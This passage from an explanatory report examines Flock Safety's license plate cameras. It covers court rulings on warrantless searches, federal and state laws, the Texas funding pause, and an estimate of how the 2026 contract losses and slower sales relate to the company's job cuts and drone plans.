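The table compares the location data in four of these cases. The totals for *Chatrie* and Norfolk are calculated from the daily rates.

| Case | Source of the data | Points per day | Period | Total points | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* | Phone company | About 100 | About four months | 12,898 | Yes |
| *Chatrie* | Google | 720 | Two hours | About 60 | Yes |
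| Norfolk | Flock | 2 to 3 | 21 days | About 40 to 60 | No |
| Oklahoma | Flock | About 2 | One month | More than 50 | Yes |

The spacing of the points explains *Chatrie*. Sixty points taken two minutes apart show nearly everything a person did in those two hours, while sixty spread over three weeks leave long gaps. The total number of points is about the same in the last three cases, so it does not explain the results. Judged by spacing, Kyle's records look like those in Norfolk, and an appeals court that cares mostly about gaps would probably reverse Hill.

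There are better arguments for her decision. Davis considered the cameras in one city of 66 square miles, in a state that no longer lets police share reads with agencies elsewhere. Hill considered an actual search of a national network, which showed where a driver had been across several states. A few dozen sightings over that distance can reveal a long journey that no local system would capture. Alaniz also had no reason to suspect Kyle of anything. His lack of suspicion does not formally affect whether he conducted a search, but the Fourth Amendment exists to prevent that kind of arbitrary police power.

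The judges also disagree about how much weight to give possible future surveillance. Hill worried that, as the cameras spread, they could become like a fleet of drones over a city. Lewis wrote that he had to rule on present facts and could not speculate about what Flock might do later. *Carpenter* gives Hill some support, because the Supreme Court said its rule had to account for more advanced systems already in use or in development. But a judge who takes that approach has to decide how many cameras are too many, and nobody has proposed a number.

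Some judges who ruled for the police found the question hard. In *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025), a federal judge in the Northern District of Ohio called it "close and difficult" before deciding that plate reader records were not yet comparable to phone records. Rulings that depend on the small number of cameras will become weaker precedents as more are installed.

The next important decisions will come from appeals courts. In September, the federal appeals court in Chicago was preparing to consider Illinois's plate readers (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in*). If it or the Fourth Circuit rules against the police, the ruling will conflict with the Fifth Circuit's decision in the Mississippi case, and the Supreme Court often takes cases to settle such conflicts. People had also sued Flock itself 23 times in federal court by late August, not counting suits against cities,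 according to Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*.

Police could keep using the cameras under a warrant requirement, which would mostly affect searches of a car's past movements, like the one Alaniz ran. Alerts about stolen cars would probably not need a warrant, because each one gives only a car's current location. Police could also search without a warrant in an emergency, such as a kidnapping, since courts already allow that for phone records. Routine searches early in an investigation would change the most, because detectives often lack the evidence to show probable cause at that stage.

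### Congress

Congress could restrict the cameras without waiting for the courts. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of Flock, which he announced in August, cannot restrict them by itself, but it could produce documents and testimony. These would be useful because much of the public information about Flock comes from the company.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the Ban Flock Act around the beginning of October. The bill would bar only federal agencies from using license plate readers, though the headline of TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional* describes it as a bill to ban the readers.

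Such a law would stop Customs and Border Protection from searching local cameras directly, as it has done before. But local police, who make up most of Flock's police customers, could keep their cameras and still run searches as a favor to federal agents.

The act had not become law by early December. If it does not pass both the House and the Senate before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to start again. A ban has some Republican support, but President Trump has said he likes the cameras, so he might well veto it.

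### State laws

States have done more than Congress. Virginia's law, which took effect on July 1, 2025, covers retention, sharing and the reasons for a search:

- Police generally have to delete reads after 21 days. Norfolk had been keeping them for 30. Reads that officers download for an investigation can last longer.
- Police can share reads only with other law enforcement agencies in Virginia.
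- Police can use the data only to investigate a crime that they reasonably suspect someone has committed, to look for a missing or endangered person, or to follow up certain hot-list alerts.

Virginia does not require a warrant. Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard than probable cause, and officers judge for themselves whether they have met it. The law would still apparently have barred Alaniz's search in Oklahoma, because he had no crime to investigate when he ran it. It also requires audits, which could catch such searches afterward.

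California's SB 34 restricts sharing about as strictly as Virginia's law does, but it requires no warrant and sets no maximum retention period, so Los Angeles could choose to keep data for five years. Illinois restricts sharing by purpose rather than by place, so its police can still share plate reads with another state to help solve a murder.

Limits based on an agency's location are easier to enforce than limits based on the purpose of a search. Software can block every agency outside California, but it cannot determine whether an officer who types "investigation" is looking for a murder suspect or an immigrant. Even when a rule is clear, someone has to check compliance, as California's years of violations showed.

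New Hampshire's plate reader law requires police to delete reads within three minutes unless they lead to an arrest or match a wanted or missing person's car. Police can still spot a stolen car as it drives past, but they have almost no history to search, so the question of whether a search needs a warrant rarely comes up. They also can't run the kind of search that identified the Brown University gunman's car.

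State limits can also help police in court. In the Norfolk case, Davis treated Virginia's law as some evidence that the public finds plate readers acceptable within those limits, although he said judges should not simply defer to legislatures. Police who want to avoid a warrant requirement therefore have a reason to support moderate restrictions.

### The Texas funding pause

The Texas Tribune reported that a Texas state agency had committed at least $30 million to the cameras. The money helped local police departments that might not have bought them on their own, and because of it, some city councils had never had to weigh the full cost.

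In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused the funding. The Tribune reported that $10.9 million was earmarked for subscriptions. Subscription money matters more than money for new equipment, because a department that stops paying for leased cameras will eventually lose them. At Sacra's older price of $2,400 per camera a year, $10.9 million would cover about 4,500 cameras for a year, compared with the 55 that League City had.

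Departments that had counted on the money had to find it elsewhere, persuade Flock to wait or give up the cameras. Flock offered them 90 days without payment and offered to let some leave without penalty. The delay gave councils time, but the penalty-free exit removed a reason to stay. If the 90 days ran from the pause, they ended in November.

Several Texas cities, including Pflugerville and Lago Vista, ended their contracts in the meantime. The pause probably made this easier, but it was not always the cause, since Pflugerville's council was reacting to outside searches of its data.

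The courts are unlikely to settle the matter for Texas soon. The Mississippi ruling came from the appeals court that also covers Texas, so federal trial judges in Texas have to follow it rather than Hill's, at least for small systems like Gautier's. The Texas legislature will decide on funding sooner, when it meets in January 2027 to write the next two-year budget. Lawmakers could begin filing bills for that session in November. Abbott can lift his pause at any time, but if the legislature leaves the cameras out of the budget, local governments will have to pay for them or give them up.

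## Flock's revenue and the causes of the job cuts

Losing nearly 300 government contracts in 2026 probably cost Flock about $30 million a year, or 6% of its recurring revenue. The company cut about 40% of its staff, so the lost contracts alone do not explain the job cuts. Slower new sales were probably a bigger cause. The backlash may have caused much of that slowdown too, but Flock has not published the figures needed to check.

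### How subscriptions become revenue

Flock charges about $2,500 a year per camera, including hardware, maintenance and updates, according to Sacra's *Anduril for your HOA*, so a town with 20 cameras would pay about $50,000 a year.

Companies that sell subscriptions usually track annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions active on a given date. If a town signs up for a $50,000-a-year subscription on December 1, Flock's ARR immediately rises by $50,000, but the company earns only about $4,200 from the town by the end of the year.

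Losing a customer also affects revenue with a delay. A town that ends its contract on December 1 has already brought in 11 months of revenue that year, so most of the loss falls in the next year. The wave of departures that began in August had little time to reduce Flock's 2026 revenue, but managers planning for 2027 would have had to account for the full loss.

Because Flock owns the cameras, it pays for them up front and earns the money back over the life of the contract. Rapid growth therefore uses up cash, and a customer that leaves early may not have covered the cost of its cameras.

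### Flock's growth and valuation

*Flock Safety has been a venture darling* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Flock raised $275 million in March 2025 at a valuation of $7.5 billion, more than twice its February 2022 valuation of $3.5 billion. Axios reported that Flock's annual recurring revenue (ARR) had passed $300 million by then. Flock told Fortune that its ARR passed $500 million in the first half of 2026.

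Sacra has published estimates for the dates in between. Where Sacra gives only a month, the monthly averages below use the middle of that month as the date.

| Date | Estimated ARR | Average monthly increase since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $285 million | |
| October 2025 | $450 million | $17 million |
| End of 2025 | $469 million | $8 million |
| March 2026 | $500 million | $12 million |

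By Sacra's estimates, Flock's growth slowed in the fall of 2025. Its annual recurring revenue rose by about $10 million a month between October and March, down from $17 million a month before that. It was still growing at about 27% a year, less than half its 65% growth in 2025. The size of the drop is uncertain because Sacra's figures are an outsider's estimates and police departments may sign more contracts at some times of year than others.

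Flock raised money again in April 2026. Primack put the valuation at $8.4 billion, while Flock told Fortune it had raised $500 million at $8.3 billion. The amount raised is less certain, because Nasdaq Private Market's *Flock Safety Stock* lists a round of only $208 million on April 8. *Equity Research* (2026), from Stop Flock, a site that opposes the company, summarizes a Sacra report that also gives about $200 million, at a share price about 6% above that of the 2025 round.

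The $500 million figure fits the valuation better than the $208 million one. A 6% rise on $7.5 billion gives $7.95 billion. Adding $500 million of new money makes that $8.45 billion, while adding $208 million makes it only about $8.16 billion. Flock may have raised the money in stages.

Flock's ARR had grown by about two-thirds since the 2025 round, but its share price had risen only 6%. Investors valued the company at about 25 times ARR in 2025 and about 17 times in 2026. They had probably begun to expect slower growth, though share prices also depend on how investors value technology companies in general.

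Investors valued Flock at $8.3 billion four months before the Washington Post published its investigation of officers stalking women. Wilkins dates the valuation to August, when Fortune reported it, which makes it look as if investors had ignored the summer's reports of stalking.

### Why slower growth can cost jobs

A fast-growing company has to hire people before the revenue to pay them arrives. Flock does not publish its costs or profits, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company with $500 million in annual revenue expects to grow 60%, to $800 million, and raises its annual costs to $750 million. If it grows only 25%, to $625 million, it loses $125 million a year and has to cut costs or find someone to cover the losses.

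Some jobs also depend on new sales rather than total revenue. A company that signs half as many new customers as it planned needs fewer people to sell and install cameras, even if every existing customer stays.

Flock's revenue targets are not public either. In September, WIRED's sources warned that lost contracts could cause the company to miss them, as Overcash notes. In a December email quoted in Slashdot's *Flock To Cut 28% of Workforce Amid AI 'Surveillance State' Backlash* (2026), the founders said they had to shrink the team "given slower growth in 2026." Both accounts describe slower growth than the company had planned, without reporting a drop in revenue.

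### How much the lost contracts cost

Wilkins wrote that criticism of Flock had evidently been "rough for the company's financial health." Ram Chellappa, a business professor at Emory University, said in WSB-TV's *Flock lays off 391 employees* (2026) that citizens influence what governments do, which eventually affects the companies that governments hire. This clearly happened to Flock, but a rough calculation shows that it is only part of the explanation.

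Flock Safety has $500 million in annual recurring revenue and counts 5,000 law enforcement agencies as customers. If those agencies accounted for all of the revenue, they would pay an average of $100,000 a year each. At that rate, Flock would have lost about $30 million in annual recurring revenue from the nearly 300 governments that Secure Justice counted as leaving in 2026.

The job cuts probably saved several times as much. If each of the roughly 661 employees who left cost Flock $150,000 to $200,000 a year in pay, benefits and other expenses, their departure saves about $100 million to $130 million a year. To save $30 million, the company would have needed to cut only 150 to 200 jobs, about a tenth of its staff.

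The $30 million figure depends on several assumptions. The table changes one at a time, using invented values to show how much each matters.

| Assumption | Estimated loss of ARR |
|---|---|
| 300 average customers out of 5,000, with all ARR from agencies | $30 million |
| Businesses and homeowners' associations pay a quarter of ARR | $22.5 million |
| Only 4,000 of the 5,000 agencies pay Flock | $37.5 million |
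| The governments that left paid twice the average | $60 million |

The size of the departing customers matters most. The Los Angeles Police Department was one of Flock's biggest government customers, according to Rogelberg (2026). The department was renegotiating its contract in July and later canceled it. Denver, which turned down a $666,000 extension, was also a much larger customer than average.

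But many of the governments that left were small. New Hanover County's contract was about $110,000 a year, including the video cameras it kept. Hillsborough's was about $41,000 a year, and one of Abington Township's cost less than $10,000. Lost contracts would have cost Flock $100 million only if the governments that left had paid more than three times the average, which seems unlikely when so many were small towns.

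Some of the lost contracts were also still bringing in money when Flock made the job cuts, such as the one in Richmond, Virginia, which runs until July 2027. But Secure Justice counts only governments, and universities and businesses have canceled contracts too, according to Daily Voice's *Flock Laying Off 28% Of Staff Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026). The lists also leave out cities that stayed with Flock but reduced their number of cameras or negotiated a lower price.

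### What else could explain the cuts

Slower new sales could have caused a much larger shortfall in Flock's budget than canceled contracts. If its annual recurring revenue had grown 65% again in 2026, it would have reached about $770 million by December. If it had grown by $10 million a month, it would have reached about $590 million. The $180 million difference is six times the estimated loss from canceled contracts.

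Flock may not have planned to repeat its 2025 growth, and no public figure shows how fast it grew after March. But even if it had aimed for only $680 million, halfway between the two figures, the shortfall would be about $90 million, still three times the estimated revenue loss from exits.

The timing also suggests that the slowdown came from weaker new sales. It had begun by the fall of 2025, before most of the customers counted by Secure Justice left. The group counted about 75 exits from January to July 2026 and 49 in the previous five years. If the departing customers were of average size, the 75 exits in 2026 cost Flock about $7.5 million, too little to explain the slowdown.

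The backlash could still have caused that slowdown. News of the immigration and abortion searches came out in May 2025, and a city council that read about them could have decided not to buy cameras. Lists of exits leave out most such decisions, because a city that never considers a contract has nothing to cancel or reject. If the backlash discouraged many potential customers, it cost Flock far more than $30 million.

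A shrinking pool of likely buyers is another possible explanation, unrelated to politics. By 2026, more than a quarter of the country's police agencies could search Flock's network. The departments that most wanted plate readers had probably already bought them, so each new sale would have taken more work. Flock could have signed up many small towns and businesses, as its spokespeople said it did, and still have added less revenue than the year before.

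Revenue from existing customers may also have become less certain. A council that delays a renewal or asks for a short extension does not count as an exit, but Flock cannot be sure of the money. In Texas, Flock let some customers go 90 days without paying after the state paused its funding. If the $10.9 million earmarked for subscriptions there covered one year, 90 days of payments would come to about $2.7 million. That is too little to matter much, unless Flock made similar concessions elsewhere.

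Some of Flock's business went to rivals. *Flock Layoffs, Axon’s Growth* (2026), published by DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras, contrasts Flock's job cuts with Axon's continued growth. Axon's success suggests that police departments have not stopped buying surveillance technology. But Axon also sells Tasers and body cameras, so its overall growth does not show how many plate reader customers it took from Flock.

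The figures show less evidence of over-hiring. Flock had about 900 employees in April 2024. Sacra estimates that its ARR was $168 million at the end of 2023 and $285 million at the end of 2024, so its ARR per employee in April was between about $190,000 and $320,000, and probably nearer the lower figure because it was early in the year. Before the October departures, Flock had about 1,600 employees and more than $500 million in ARR, or at least $310,000 per employee. Its staff had therefore not grown faster than its revenue since 2024, though it may well have grown too large for the revenue managers now expected in 2027.

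Flock probably spent a lot on new products. Axios reported an estimated price of $300 million for Aerodome, the drone company Flock bought in 2024, which is more than Flock's ARR at the end of that year. Flock may have paid partly in its own shares, but it then had to pay engineers to develop the drones.

Vandals added to Flock's costs. Gioino reports that people have painted, rammed and chainsawed cameras in at least 36 states. Flock presumably pays for many of the replacements.

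Measuring each of these causes would require Flock's own accounts. The most useful figures would be its ARR in December and how much it gained from new customers and lost from departing ones during the year. In December, Overcash was still citing the ARR figure from the first half of the year. Flock's revenue target, its cash and the share of its revenue that comes from police are also missing. Those figures would show whether Flock was running short of money or cutting costs early to avoid a shortage.

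### Whether AI replaced the workers

Neither the main news reports nor the published passages of the founders' email attribute the job cuts to AI replacing workers. Headlines that mention both AI and layoffs, such as Slashdot's, can give that impression, but they refer to the AI in Flock's cameras.

Companies that cut jobs because of AI sometimes say so. The founders of the internet company Cloudflare wrote in *Building for the future* that their staff changes were "not a cost-cutting exercise" but a redesign of the company for "the agentic AI era." Flock, by contrast, said it needed to control its costs. AI tools may make it easier for Flock to manage with fewer engineers, but there is no public evidence that this influenced the decision.

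### One political risk shared by many customers

In an opinion piece for Fortune, Overcash argues that investors overestimated how safe Flock's revenue was. All of its contracts depended on the public continuing to accept the same technology, a dependence he calls "political concentration risk." The company looked well diversified because it had hundreds of government customers, none of them large enough to decide its future.

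The argument is about whether customers leave independently. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers and each has a 5% chance of leaving each year. If they decide separately, about 50 leave in a typical year, and almost always between 30 and 70. Now suppose that 2% leave in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth year a scandal drives away 32%. The average is still 50 a year, but the company loses 320 customers in the bad year.

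The exits from Flock in August 2026 looked more like the second case, since cities across the country were reacting to the same news. Texas is Overcash's best example, because one decision by the governor disrupted funding for many local customers at once. One city's exit can also prompt another's, as in Richmond, Virginia.

Overcash acknowledges that nobody knows how much of Flock's slowdown was political, and that competition and other commercial pressures may have contributed. But he says little about private customers, such as businesses and homeowners' associations. They can also face public pressure, but their contracts do not depend on council votes or governors' orders.

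He also does not consider the customers who stayed. If about 6% of agencies left, about 94% stayed in what its founders describe as Flock's hardest year. A subscription business can survive that rate of loss if it keeps finding new customers. The shared risk is more dangerous for a company whose investors and hiring plans assume rapid growth, because a scandal that causes few cancellations can still stop new sales everywhere.

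His example of Denver shows a political risk to one vendor rather than to plate readers in general, because the city replaced Flock with Axon. Investors could have reduced that risk by owning shares in both companies. That would not have helped in Englewood, Colorado, which turned down Axon's cameras as well.

### The business plan after the cuts

Primack reported that, besides drones and safer plate readers, Flock plans to offer technology unrelated to crime that would serve the "public good." ABC News described the coming products as "community safety" tools, which could be closer to what Flock already sells. The company has not said what these products will do.

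News outlets disagree about what will happen to the drone business. ABC News reported that Flock would run Aerodome as an independent brand with its own engineers. Primack instead reported that Flock was merging its drone team into its broader technology products team. TechSpot's report was similar to Primack's but added that one leader would run the drone business.

The summary that Flock Safety posted with the announcement does not describe how the company will organize its drone business. Cox, who obtained the internal email and read the public post, wrote only that Flock was consolidating its drone product under one leader, which is compatible with a separate brand and engineering team. ABC News's account is probably more accurate because it is more specific. Others may have taken "consolidating" to mean a merger with the rest of the company.

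The drones can fly at up to 60 miles per hour, according to AJC's *Flock Safety's fastest-growing business is police drones* (2026). Police in Dunwoody, an Atlanta suburb, use one to locate incidents and gather information before officers arrive. In August, Langley called drones "probably our fastest growing business," according to TechRadar's *'Do not normalize mass surveillance'*. By December, the company was calling drones its fastest-growing business without the qualifier.

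Flock has not published its drone revenue, and drones could be its fastest-growing product while still bringing in little money. For example, a product that triples its revenue from $10 million to $30 million adds $20 million, the same as a $400 million product growing 5%. Drone revenue would have to become much larger to make up for slow growth in plate readers.

Some of the drone revenue may not be secure yet. Flock's contract with Everett, Washington, gives the city 365 days to opt out of the drone service. If other contracts have the same clause, Flock could lose some of its newest customers within a year of signing them.

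Drones also do little to reduce the political risk that Overcash describes. Flock sells them mainly to police departments, whose budgets depend on the same councils that have been voting on its cameras. TechSpot's *Flock's fastest-growing business is 60 mph police drones* (2026) notes that the drones can read license plates from the air, and privacy groups have already objected to them much as they did to the roadside cameras. Products unrelated to crime might attract less opposition, but Flock would first have to persuade cities to trust it with them.
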